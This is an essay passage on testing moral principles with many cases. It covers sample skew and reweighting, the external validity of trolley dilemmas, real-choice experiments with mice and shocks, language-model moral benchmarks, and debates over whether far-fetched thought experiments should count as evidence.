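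Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each feature was equally likely to go with either option, and tested a larger group of models on the new dilemmas. One version of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of them, and its results on the balanced set correctly showed little or no preference on many features. Larger models, including GPT-4, had more consistent preferences that differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. GPT-4 judged only 10,000 balanced dilemmas because of the cost, but these were better evidence of its preferences than 50,000 unbalanced ones. The new dilemmas were still all about cars with failed brakes, so balancing them did not make them any more like ordinary driving.

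### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Defenders of exhaustive case-testing can reply that a skewed set is easy to correct. The researcher in the invented example could weight each everyday case by 19.8 and each dilemma by about 0.01, so that both kinds have the same shares as in life. The measured fit would then be 70.3%.

Reweighting corrects the skew, and a larger test then makes the result more precise. The reweighted result depends almost entirely on the everyday cases. A test of 1,000 cases contains only 50 of them, so the standard error is about 6.4 points. A test of a million contains 50,000, which reduces the standard error to 0.2 points. The researcher doesn't need to know the shares exactly. If dilemmas made up 10% of moral decisions instead of 1%, the fit would be 72.8%, still far below 96.6%.

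However, she has to label each case correctly, and the everyday cases in her set have to be typical of everyday cases in life. If most of those everyday cases are about office politics, reweighting will magnify that skew. Meng, who quotes Gelman's remark that "Survey weighting is a mess", says that weighting often reduces error in surveys but can't be expected to make *r* small enough for a large population. The ideal weights depend on each person's chance of being in the sample, which researchers rarely know. If they underestimate someone's very small chance, that person gets an enormous weight.

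Researchers can also generate more of the kinds of cases that are scarce. *D2VBench* (2026) lists 158 values, spreads its dilemmas evenly among them and removes near-duplicates. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) used a model to write dilemmas by combining items from four lists, covering moral tensions, relationships, settings and complicating factors, and kept only those on which three language models disagreed strongly. Each method favors one view of which cases matter over another. An even spread gives rare values as much room as common ones, so it doesn't reflect how often each comes up. Selecting for disagreement may find cases that separate rival principles, but it removes the easy decisions that people face most often.

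Neither remedy helps with a kind of case that nobody thought to include. Reweighting fails because zero cases multiplied by any weight is still zero, and targeted generation requires someone to name the target. Suppose that, unknown to the researcher, 10% of moral decisions belong to a missing kind, and the principle fits 70.3% of the rest. Its overall fit could be anything from about 63%, if it fails every missing case, to about 73%, if it passes them all. A billion more cases of the listed kinds would not narrow that range.

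Brunswik's experimenter didn't need a list of situations. Stopping people at random moments to ask what moral decisions they face could likewise turn up kinds of case that no researcher had imagined. A kind that made up 1% of those decisions would have about an 84% chance of appearing in a sample of 180, and would almost certainly appear in a sample of 1,000. More volume helps here, but the researcher still has to decide whose lives to sample, and Brunswik admitted that he had never precisely defined the population of situations in his own experiment. A student's month is also unlikely to include a plague quarantine or an executor with somebody's ashes. Rare, high-stakes cases, and cases where two principles lead to different verdicts, will usually have to come from someone who looks for them.

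## How far trolley dilemmas predict moral judgment elsewhere

Trolley dilemmas are rare, high-stakes cases, deliberately devised. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) traces the first to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. In her case, the driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where one is. Foot expected readers to agree at once that he may turn the tram. She then compared him with someone who kills one person for organs to save five, which seems plainly wrong. She argued that the distinction between avoiding injury and bringing aid explains such differences better than the doctrine of double effect does. Thomson later created Switch by replacing the driver with a bystander, and added Push, which takes place on a footbridge.

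Psychologists had good reasons to borrow these cases, which are short, easy to vary one detail at a time, and already familiar to philosophers. The cases also led to influential theories, such as Joshua Greene's proposal that emotion makes us refuse to harm the one while deliberate reasoning favours saving the five. Bauman and colleagues counted at least 136 behavioural science papers since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported new experiments.

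### Three complaints

Bauman and colleagues object to the outlandish settings of trolley dilemmas, which they think give the results low external validity, meaning the findings may not hold in other moral situations. They do not object to asking whether some people may be harmed for the sake of others. A manager choosing whom to lay off faces that question, as does a hospital short of medicine.

Their first objection is that the cases are funny. They gave each of 84 students either Switch or Push. Of those given Switch, 33% found it at least a little funny, compared with 63% of those given Push, although students thought pushing was much more wrong. People tend to take things less seriously when they find them funny, so some of these students may not have given the deaths their full weight.

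The cases are also unlike the moral situations people usually meet. When 223 people rated realism on a scale from 1 to 7, Push averaged 3.5 and Switch 3.9, while a question about whether a young woman should be able to have an abortion averaged 6.5. The older Heinz dilemma, in which a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, is a fairer comparison because he too must break a rule to save a life. It averaged 4.8.

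People's verdicts can change when they don't believe the scenario. Students often doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley, or ask why the workers can't step aside. In two experiments that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, 5% and 12% of participants said they couldn't take the description seriously. The researchers excluded them, but the remaining participants' choices still depended on how likely they thought the plan was to work.

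The last complaint is that trolley cases engage different psychological processes from other moral situations. Normally, the more strongly people hold a moral view, the less they want a friend, colleague or doctor who rejects it. When Bauman and colleagues asked 48 people about Switch and Push, they found this pattern only among those who thought the scenarios relatively realistic. The sample was small, and the realism score included questions about how funny the cases were, so the result doesn't show whether disbelief or amusement made the difference. Bauman and colleagues compare trolley cases to fruit flies, which are useful for studying genes because their DNA works much as ours does, but useless for studying bones.

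At least one trolley finding carries over to more ordinary settings. According to *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people show the usual difference between Switch and Push when the victims would lose a job, income or property instead of their lives. Those cases were still hypothetical, so they can't show what people would actually do.

### Five mice and one mouse

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared answers to hypothetical dilemmas with a real choice. Students in Belgium first rated ten hypothetical dilemmas. One asks whether to push a man through a locked window to his death so that five children can escape a fire (British Psychological Society, *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, 2018).

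A week or two later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one containing five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine didn't actually shock any mice. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

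Only 16% of the students facing real mice did not press the button, compared with 34% of those imagining them. Greene's theory seems to predict the opposite, since real animals should arouse more emotion and therefore more reluctance to harm the one mouse.

Students' answers to the ten dilemmas helped predict what they said they would do in the imagined version. The odds ratio was 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection between approving of sacrifice and pressing the button. For the real choice it was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. However, students who approved more of sacrifice felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision, and those of them who pressed the button did so faster.

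Many students suspected a trick. On average they were 55% sure that no shock would come, but only 12 were certain, and the average discomfort rating was 5.3 out of 7. Leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the main results.

### What the critics said

Four groups of critics replied in the same journal, and Bostyn and Roets answered them in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). The most damaging criticism came from Evans and Brandt, who pointed out that finding a significant link in one group but not the other does not show that the links differ. They tested the difference directly, and it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this and called the study "dramatically underpowered" for that comparison, but they still thought a difference more likely than not.

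The published figures support Evans and Brandt's caution. They imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the real experiment, which includes the 2.14 from the imagined one. Only about 31 students let the five mice take the shock, so there was little variation in behaviour to predict. The evidence that people choose differently when the mice are real is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their hypothetical answers are useless for predicting what each person will do.

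Plunkett and Greene objected to how the study measured moral preferences. Students had rated both sacrificing the one and refusing to, and subtracting one rating from the other gave a score that came close to predicting the real choice. Bostyn and Roets replied that this score can be the same for a student who finds both options acceptable and one who finds neither acceptable. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley dilemmas are better at explaining why the same person judges Switch and Push differently than at sorting people into types. If so, the dilemmas could be bad at predicting individuals' behaviour but good at revealing which features of a case affect a verdict. Bostyn and Roets thought the dilemmas could be useful for both.

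Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) pointed out that few of us will ever face a real trolley dilemma, but we often judge people who have faced something like one. Bostyn and Roets agreed that hypothetical judgments matter for this reason. They added that similar conflicts are common, because even a white lie sets a harm against a greater good.

Colman, Gold and Pulford objected to deceiving participants and noted that they had already run trolley experiments with real consequences. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes one in which participants could click a switch to take meals from one child in a Ugandan orphanage instead of from five. More people acted than in a standard trolley case, which resembles the result with the mice, but the victims and the harm also differed. Bostyn and Roets replied that the children benefited whatever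 participants chose, because the experiment had provided the meals.

### Real shocks and a second round

The same research group later ran the experiment with people instead of mice, using real shocks. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) reported on 438 participants, and a later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, added a second study that brought the total to 794. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants answered hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later, where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to shock the third instead. To do so, the participant might have to walk up to that person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

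This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn's own essay calls the connection "only very modest". Acting up close rather than from a distance made no significant difference, though it often does in hypothetical cases such as Push and Drop. But pressing a button on someone's shoulder to give them a brief shock is very different from pushing a man to his death, so the experiment doesn't show that physical contact never matters in real life.

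Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn says that someone's first choice did not predict their second. Two thirds of people could still have made the same choice twice if one option was popular in both rounds. If 77% of people had chosen it each time, and their two choices were unrelated, about 35% would have switched.

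Participants gave reasons besides the number of victims and a refusal to cause harm. Some thought that two people suffering together were better off than one suffering alone. Others did not want to be responsible and preferred to leave the matter to fate. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before". Standard trolley dilemmas leave out what happened earlier, so they can't be used to test whether a principle gives the right answer in a second round.

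Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) used trolley dilemmas that put money instead of lives at stake. In 15 scenarios, each of 301 people decided which of two groups of participants would lose their one-dollar bonuses. All 301 had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in those questions were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise losses throughout the new task. But in some of the new scenarios one track was empty, so everyone's bonus could be saved. When Dickinson considered only the scenarios with money on both tracks, the ones that resemble Switch, the gap fell to 7 points and the evidence for it was weak.

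Dickinson describes the results of the mouse experiments, which Bostyn and colleagues repeated in 2025, as mixed. *Beyond Trolleyology* reaches a similar conclusion about the wider evidence and adds that many studies measured both judgment and behaviour only once. Single measurements contain a lot of error, which can hide a real connection. Trolley judgments probably predict related behaviour to some extent, but not well enough to infer what a particular person will do.

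### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

A trolley verdict is also incomplete evidence about someone's moral views. Psychologists often call diverting the wagon the utilitarian answer because it matches what utilitarianism implies. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) objects that ordinary people who give this answer usually don't share a utilitarian outlook, and that commonsense moral ideas explain their verdicts better. Someone can sacrifice one person to save five without thinking that everyone's well-being counts equally.

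*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, by Kahane, Everett and colleagues, separates two parts of utilitarianism. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone's well-being, even when this requires self-sacrifice. The paper's Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four are about instrumental harm, including one that it is sometimes morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Five are about impartial beneficence, including one that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could give it to causes that do a great deal of good.

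Kahane and colleagues report that the two attitudes were independent in the general public but closely associated in moral philosophers. A philosopher's views on collateral damage are therefore a reasonable guide to her views on charity, which isn't true of most people. The mouse experiment gives another reason not to equate approval of sacrifice with concern for others. Students who approved more of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas tended to score slightly lower on empathic concern and higher on a measure of psychopathy, although neither trait predicted what they did with the real mice.

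Language models can also combine these attitudes in different ways. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the nine statements to 15 models, now several generations old. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, to reduce the influence of the answer format, and asked each question ten times. They discarded 5 of the 30 average scores because the models' answers were too inconsistent.

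Nine of the 11 models with a usable score for instrumental harm were significantly less willing to accept it than the general public. Ten of the 14 with a usable score for impartial beneficence supported it significantly more than the public. The most common pattern was therefore to reject sacrificing people and favour helping everyone, which matched none of the moral theories the researchers compared. Results were similar for the nine models they tested on an expanded set of 90 new statements.

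| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |

Both Gemini models firmly rejected instrumental harm, with scores only 0.12 apart. But Gemini Pro 1.0 strongly supported impartial beneficence, while its successor supported it less than the average person does. A researcher who asked only about sacrificing people would have concluded that the two models' moral views were almost the same.

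Trolley cases may not even give a clear picture of attitudes to harm. Himmelreich found that all four OpenAI models he tested favoured diverting the wagon when he reworded Switch, but on Push they often refused to answer or rejected the sacrifice. Testing only Switch would make these models seem much more willing to harm people than testing only Push would.

### Predicting conduct and testing a principle

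Even if trolley verdicts didn't predict conduct at all, they might still be good evidence about moral principles, because people don't always do what they think is right. Ines is certain that a man on his way to lunch should stop for an injured cyclist. If she once drove past one because she is terrified of blood, that wouldn't be a reason to think driving past is acceptable.

The choice in the laboratory isn't automatically the better judgment, either. The students with the mice were rushed and very uncomfortable, which made it hard to reach a considered judgment. Their choices are better evidence of how people behave under pressure, but someone thinking calmly at a desk may be better able to judge what the students should have done.

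When people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict what they do, there is still reason to ask why. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may answer partly to look virtuous, or may misjudge a situation they have never experienced. In either case, the answer may not be a considered judgment, and it shouldn't count for or against a principle.

The judge may also have been imagining a different case from the one described. If she refuses to push the heavy man because she doubts that his body would stop the trolley, she expects that pushing him would leave six people dead instead of one. Her refusal is then consistent with saving as many lives as possible, but a researcher would record it as a counterexample to that principle. A machine that learned to predict human verdicts could reproduce this mistake in every new version of Push.

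Sometimes neither verdict is mistaken. A participant who gives the shock to the single person in the first round and lets the pair take it in the second may not be contradicting herself, because the single person has already suffered by then. A principle should either account for that reason or reject it.

Predicting conduct matters more if the principle is meant as a guide, since a guide that people accept but ignore in practice is ineffective. Even then, good prediction wouldn't show that the guide gives the right advice, because a prejudiced verdict may predict prejudiced behaviour very well.

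Whether trolley cases are good tests depends on which principles we are comparing. Switch and Push are useful for comparing double effect with the principle that we should always save the greatest number, because the two principles conflict in Push. But Everett and Kahane (2020) point out in *Switching tracks?* that sacrificial dilemmas capture only one of the conflicts between utilitarianism and common sense.

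Suppose someone holds that we may sacrifice one person whenever this saves more people, but we never have to give up anything of our own to help a stranger. Her principle matches utilitarianism on Switch, Push, and a million other cases in which a bystander decides which strangers will die. To tell the two apart, we would have to ask her whether a rich man should give away money he doesn't need.

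## Whether far-fetched cases should count as evidence

Some cases that separate rival moral principles are common, such as rich people who could give away more than they do. Many others hardly ever occur, so philosophers make them up. Critics reply that we learn little about right and wrong from verdicts about someone kidnapped and connected to a violinist, or about an impossible monster. If they are correct, a program that can quickly write a million such cases won't help much in testing principles.

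### What makes a case far-fetched

Some far-fetched cases are merely improbable. Suppose a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot only by hanging a man he knows to be innocent, and the sheriff is certain that nobody will ever find out. No law of nature rules this out, but hardly any sheriff has been in that position.

Other cases are physically impossible. *Experiment THIS!*, an essay on thought experiments, quotes a distinction from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) between "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, and cases that are only technically impossible, such as one that needs a machine nobody can build yet.

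A case can also be stripped of context, meaning that its author leaves out facts that would matter in real life or stipulates that they don't hold. These cases needn't be improbable. Every day, people refuse to lend a neighbour £20, but we can't judge one of these refusals without knowing something about the neighbours' history.

### Intuitions outside their usual range

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, argued that strange cases can't refute utilitarianism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

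1. Our moral intuitions come from our upbringing and experience, and they are sound because they give acceptable answers in common cases.
2. Far-fetched cases are not common cases.
3. So our intuitions about far-fetched cases are not evidence against a principle.

Utilitarianism seems to imply that the sheriff should hang the innocent man, and most people recoil from this. Hare was glad that they do, because a society is better off if its members are horrified by killing the innocent. But he thought this horror came from good upbringing and didn't show that the hanging would be wrong in that peculiar case. He gave the same reply to Bernard Williams's story about a man who can save nineteen villagers from execution by shooting a twentieth himself. Hare thought the story showed only that a decent person would shoot the villager with great repugnance.

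DeGrazia and Millum draw the opposite conclusion from a case much like the sheriff's. They count it against a version of utilitarianism if that version implies that punishing an innocent person to calm an angry mob could be permissible.

Anyone who uses reflective equilibrium should hesitate before siding with Hare, because he distrusted intuitions about common cases too. He thought that simple, intuitive principles are good enough for most of daily life, but that we have to choose them by "critical thinking", which works out what is best for everyone affected without appealing to moral intuitions. He thought it was viciously circular to check intuitions against other intuitions, and he complained that people who speak of balancing them in reflective equilibrium never explain how. If Ines ignored the sheriff case for Hare's reason, she would also have to ignore her verdicts about the forgotten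 loan and the injured cyclist.

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, a Brains Blog summary of his 2017 book of the same name, the philosopher Edouard Machery accepts that we are usually good at telling right from wrong. But he argues that philosophical cases tend to have "disturbing properties" that stop us using this ability properly. They are unusual, their superficial details are hard to disentangle from the point at issue, and they separate features that normally occur together. For example, shoving someone to his death normally does more harm than good, but in Push it does more good than harm.

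Machery thinks there is a reason for this. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains that rival theories tend to agree about everyday cases, so philosophers have to use strange ones to tell them apart, and the strangeness makes the verdicts unreliable. This would be a serious problem for exhaustive case-testing, because the cases most useful for comparing theories would be the ones that judges get wrong most often.

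The conflict can be avoided at least sometimes. The case of the executor who tips a dead man's ashes into a flower bed separates Ines's two principles and is easy to picture. Herman Cappelen argues in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* that unusual cases aren't troubling in themselves. We can tell that a man in a diving suit who steals a blind woman's sandwich on a Ferris wheel is acting wrongly, even though probably nobody has ever seen this happen.

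Machery's evidence consists largely of order effects, wording effects and differences between demographic groups. In a reply to critics, he acknowledges that researchers didn't sample the cases they tested from any defined population. He generalises instead from the properties he thinks disturb our judgments, and distrusts any case that has them, while allowing for exceptions. *X-Phi within its Proper Bounds* (2024) rejects this, on the grounds that the premises of his argument for unreliability, once made precise, are either self-defeating or unjustified. It still seems reasonable to draw a more modest conclusion, that we should be more careful with a case that separates features we usually see together than with one that is merely rare.

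### What the description leaves out

During the Second World War, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire was questioning a prisoner who faced certain death, and could not bring himself to promise the man falsely that he would live. Thomas Nagel retells this in *Types of Intuition*, in the London Review of Books, as a real example of the strong moral reactions that philosophers usually provoke with artificial cases. A reader who is unsure what to think of Hampshire can ask what the prisoner had done or what he knew. Those questions have answers, even if nobody can now find them, whereas the sheriff is invented and there is nothing more to know about him than his author wrote down.

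Another argument against far-fetched cases is that readers may not be judging the case the author intended. A verdict often depends on facts that a short description leaves open. Readers supply those facts from ordinary experience, and may keep supplying them after the author has excluded them. For example, someone who reads that nobody will ever discover the sheriff's secret may still feel that such secrets come out. Jakob Elster, in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), urges caution for similar reasons but doesn't rule out such cases altogether.

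Even if every reader imagined the same case, we would still have to apply the verdict to real life. Dancy (1985), in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, considers a real case that shares every feature that explained our verdict on an imaginary one but differs in other ways. Given his holism about reasons, the real case needn't get the same verdict. He therefore calls it hopeless to extract principles from imaginary cases and apply them to real ones. An imaginary case can show only how important a feature can be.

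Allen Wood and Barbara Fried object to trolley cases on related grounds. Wood, in a commentary published in Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), objects that these cases leave out most of what we would normally use to decide, such as who is responsible for the track, what rules apply there and what else the bystander could do, so that little remains except the number of deaths. Fried, in *What Does Matter?* (2012), objects that in a trolley case we know exactly who will die if we act, whereas most dangerous conduct in real life puts a small risk on people nobody can identify in advance. A rule about when to kill one person to save five doesn't settle how fast an ambulance driver should go when speed helps her patient but makes her slightly more likely to hit a pedestrian.

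Fried's complaint is about coverage, and it implies that a million variations on Switch could leave out most of the ethics of risk. It gives us no reason to think that anyone has judged Switch wrongly. An author can partly answer Wood's complaint by putting the missing facts back and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Principles for creatures like us

A third argument grants that our verdicts on strange cases may be correct, and denies that they matter:

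1. Moral principles are meant to guide creatures like us in circumstances like ours.
2. Far-fetched cases involve other creatures or other circumstances.
3. So a principle can give the wrong answer in a far-fetched case and still be a correct principle.

Hare compared choosing a moral rule with deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, it is rational to wear one. Someone who refuses because he keeps thinking about burning cars makes the mistake that Hare saw in novelists and philosophers. Hare's general rule was to weigh the size of the good or bad effects in each kind of case against how likely that case is to occur. A rare harm can therefore outweigh a common benefit if it is large enough. If belts did 20 times as much harm in each collision where they hurt as they prevented in each collision where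 they helped, then over 100 severe collisions they would cause 100 units of harm and prevent 95, and we would be better off without them.

Hare invented strange cases himself. *Slaves and Citizens* describes his imaginary land of Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all, and poor but free people from a neighbouring island regularly try to become slaves. Hare accepted that it would be right not to abolish slavery there. But he thought real masters were unlikely to treat slaves humanely, so Juba gave no reason to tolerate slavery in our world.

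This is convincing as a defence of a guide, but a standard has to explain why slavery is wrong, and Juba matters a great deal to that explanation. If slavery is wrong only because of how masters behave and what it does to people's well-being, it isn't wrong in Juba. Anyone sure that owning people would be wrong even there needs a different explanation, which will apply to real slavery too.

The argument also excludes fewer cases than it seems to. An answer on the website AskPhilosophers distinguishes unlikely events in the world we know from changes to the whole context of life. On one view of morality, we can disregard a case set in an almost empty world, because ours will never again be so thinly populated. But on the same view, we can still use a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm about machines that save children. We can imagine such machines in the world as it is, and imagining them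 helps us think about what people in affluent countries owe to children far away.

### Refuting a principle and isolating a feature

People who use far-fetched cases often have a reply to these objections. If someone claims that a kind of act is wrong in every possible situation, one possible situation in which it isn't wrong refutes her claim, however remote that situation is. She can limit her principle to people and circumstances roughly like ours, but then she should say which differences would matter and why. This reasoning is sound, but it refutes her claim only if the verdict about the case is right. It therefore answers the argument about creatures like us, but not the two arguments about unreliable and misdirected verdicts.

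Artificial cases can also isolate a single feature, as experiments do. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Kamm points out that real cases seldom contain only the factors we want to compare, so we may have to construct ones that do. DeGrazia and Millum describe a well-known attempt by James Rachels. Two uncles each intend to drown a nephew in the bath. One does it. The other sees his nephew slip before he can act, and watches him drown. If the second uncle is as bad as the first, the distinction between killing and letting die seems to make no moral difference here. Kagan's additive fallacy is the mistake of concluding from this that it makes no difference in any case.

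In *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), James Wilson argues that thought experiments, like other experiments, should have both kinds of validity. A case has internal validity if the verdict shows what its author says it shows about the imagined situation. Wilson thinks philosophers neglect external validity. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) identifies five uses of imaginary cases and recommends assessing a case by its role in an argument. It concludes that problems with internal or external validity are not decisive objections to the method. Adrian Walsh's "moderate defence" of 2011 likewise separates legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

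Some uses of cases hardly depend on gut reactions. DeGrazia and Millum mention A. John Simmons's example of a chairman who asks whether anyone objects to his proposal and hears nothing. Readers who conclude that the silent members have consented, provided they were free to speak, are applying a view of consent they already held, which the case helps them put into words.

### The violinist, the monster and the bomb

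In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Thomson asks you to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, only your blood is of the right type, and a society of music lovers has kidnapped you so that your kidneys can clean his blood. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you disconnect yourself before then. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself. She uses the case to argue against the claim that a right to life always outweighs a person's right to decide what happens to her own body. That claim would imply that abortion is wrong if a fetus is a person.

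The story is improbable, but readers can imagine it easily, and it works well as an objection to that claim. It doesn't show that abortion is usually permissible, because most pregnancies don't begin with a kidnapping and a fetus isn't a stranger to the woman carrying it.

Crooked Timber's *Moral philosophy, casuistry and the ethics of organ donation* (2010) argues for staying closer to reality and proposes an only mildly hypothetical replacement. A driver has injured someone through his own fault, only a donation of blood or organs at the scene can save the victim, and we are asked whether the law should compel the driver to donate. This case is easier to believe, but it changes the question, because the driver is to blame for the victim's condition and would have to start helping, whereas Thomson's prisoner is blameless and wants to stop. A realistic case isn't necessarily a better test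 if it introduces new features.

Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a being that gains far more well-being from consuming things than others lose by giving them up. Utilitarianism seems to imply that we should give it everything, including our lives. Most people think this is absurd. But Parfit replied that we can't imagine, even dimly, a life so good that it would be worth more than everyone else's put together, and this weakens the objection.

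A milder version of Nozick's case produces a different reaction. Suppose one dose of a drug would relieve a thousand times as much suffering in a very sick child as in any of the adults who want it. Few people would call the child a monster or begrudge her the drug. Some of the resistance to Nozick's case may therefore come from picturing the monster as a greedy stranger.

The case may also stop being remote. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could one day get much more well-being than people do from the same resources. A principle designed only for creatures like us would give no guidance on what to do about them.

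The ticking bomb is the most politically important of the three. Police have captured a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and only torture will make him reveal its location in time. Davis's *Imaginary Cases in Ethics* is especially concerned with the use of such cases in contemporary defences of torture. Henry Shue, in *Torture* (1978), couldn't see how to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this, but he remarked that "artificial cases make bad ethics" and refused to conclude anything about real torture from it.

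In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue explained that the case goes wrong by adding helpful features that reality lacks, such as certainty that the police have the right man and that he will promptly tell the truth. It also leaves out bad features of reality, above all the institution needed to train and supply competent torturers.

The additions alone make an enormous difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the police are 90% sure there is a bomb, 80% sure that the prisoner belongs to the group responsible if there is one, and 50% sure that such a member would know where it is. If torture would then have a 30% chance of getting the truth in time, the overall chance of success is

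$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.108$$

or about 11%, compared with 100% in the story.

The ticking bomb case is still a possible counterexample to the principle that torture is wrong in every conceivable situation. But it does not refute a law forbidding officials to torture, because such a law has to deal with officials who are often mistaken about what they think they know. Spino (2012), in *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases*, agrees that the case has no value as a counterexample to policies against torture, though he thinks such cases have an important role.

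### How much weight to give a strange verdict

We could give far-fetched cases full weight, so that a firm verdict about a monster counts as much as one about a loan, or we could discount them. How we should discount them depends on what the principle is for. Hare's weighting by probability and size of effect suits a principle meant to guide everyday decisions. But if the principle is meant as a standard of what is right, rarity alone doesn't make a case worse evidence, and we should discount a verdict according to how likely it is to be mistaken.

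A third policy counts a verdict only if it stays the same when details are added. The tester fills in facts that the description left open and asks for a verdict again. If the verdict changes, she has to decide whether the new fact is morally relevant. If it isn't, she should discard the verdict. If it is, the description covered several different cases, and she should treat them separately.

| Case | Full weight | Discounted weight | Only if robust to detail |
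|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | Refutes the claim that a right to life always wins | Counts somewhat against it | Refutes it |
| Utility monster | Refutes utilitarianism | Counts slightly against it | Doesn't count, since nobody can fill in the monster's life |
| Ticking bomb | Refutes an absolute ban on torture | Counts slightly against it | Counts only if the verdict survives learning how the torturer trained |

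Thomson's violinist case passes because most of its details make no difference. The man could be a cellist or a plumber. Thomson noticed that how long he needs your kidneys does matter. She thought it would be indecent to refuse if he needed them for only an hour, although he still wouldn't have a right to them. The length of time is a relevant fact, so it is reasonable for it to affect her judgment, and her counterexample still holds.

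Robustness seems the best of these policies for testing standards, but if our intuitions are wrong about every version of a case, they will agree with one another and pass the test.

### When remote cases cost almost nothing

A philosopher who invents ten strange cases in a career can examine each one. Whether to count far-fetched cases as evidence matters much more when an AI generates a million, particularly if it is told to look for counterexamples, because it will then tend to produce remote cases, where principles disagree most.

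Giving full weight to judgments about far-fetched cases would rule out every exceptionless principle, even a correct one. Suppose a judge, human or machine, is wrong about only one such case in 100. Judging a million of them would then produce about 10,000 false counterexamples to a correct principle.

Discounting verdicts on remote cases reduces the influence of each one, but a generator can produce so many remote cases that their verdicts together outweigh an ordinary one. Suppose two principles disagree about a case and one of them must be right. If the judge is right about 95% of ordinary cases, a single ordinary verdict favours one principle by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. If she is right about only 60% of remote cases, a remote verdict favours it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Eight remote verdicts for the same principle would give odds of 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, which is more than the ordinary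 verdict gives.

But those odds depend on the judge's mistakes being independent. Eight cases about pushing, like eight cases from one template, may provide little more evidence than one. The discount therefore has to apply to the whole group of similar cases as well as to each case.

Robustness suits a machine better, because adding detail to cases is tedious for people but easy for a program. If a counterexample had to hold in three versions of a case, and the judge erred independently on 1% of each, the 10,000 false counterexamples would shrink to about one. Errors shared by all three versions would remain, so a person would still have to examine the counterexamples that passed.

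Remote cases can also be useful when their verdicts get no weight. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, reports Dancy's view that cases remind us of features that might matter, giving us a "checklist". Jackson thinks they do more than this, because going through cases can also help people appreciate something new. Suppose a generator had shown Ines a story in which a dragon forces a knight to promise it his castle. She might have no idea what anyone owes a dragon, but the story would have reminded her that people sometimes make promises under threat. She could then have tested her principle on a promise made to a mugger.

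### Agents in situations nobody has faced

Some far-fetched cases may become ordinary for AI agents. Lazar argues that as these systems become more capable and general, they are more likely to meet situations unlike those they were trained on, where machine learning is weakest. An agent might have to choose between options that all carry some risk of human extinction, or weigh a tiny chance of an enormous disaster against a high chance of modest benefits. Philosophers disagree about such choices, and few people have ever had to make one.

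Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could take in every feature of a new situation at once and would need no intuitions. A language model is more like a human, because its dispositions come from the examples it learned from. Lazar finds some sign that this matters in his tests with Ajayi and Chowdhury, where models' preferences were more coherent on statements that resembled their alignment training than on others. He suggests that the character a model gets from training may break down far from the training examples, though he hasn't yet tested this explanation.

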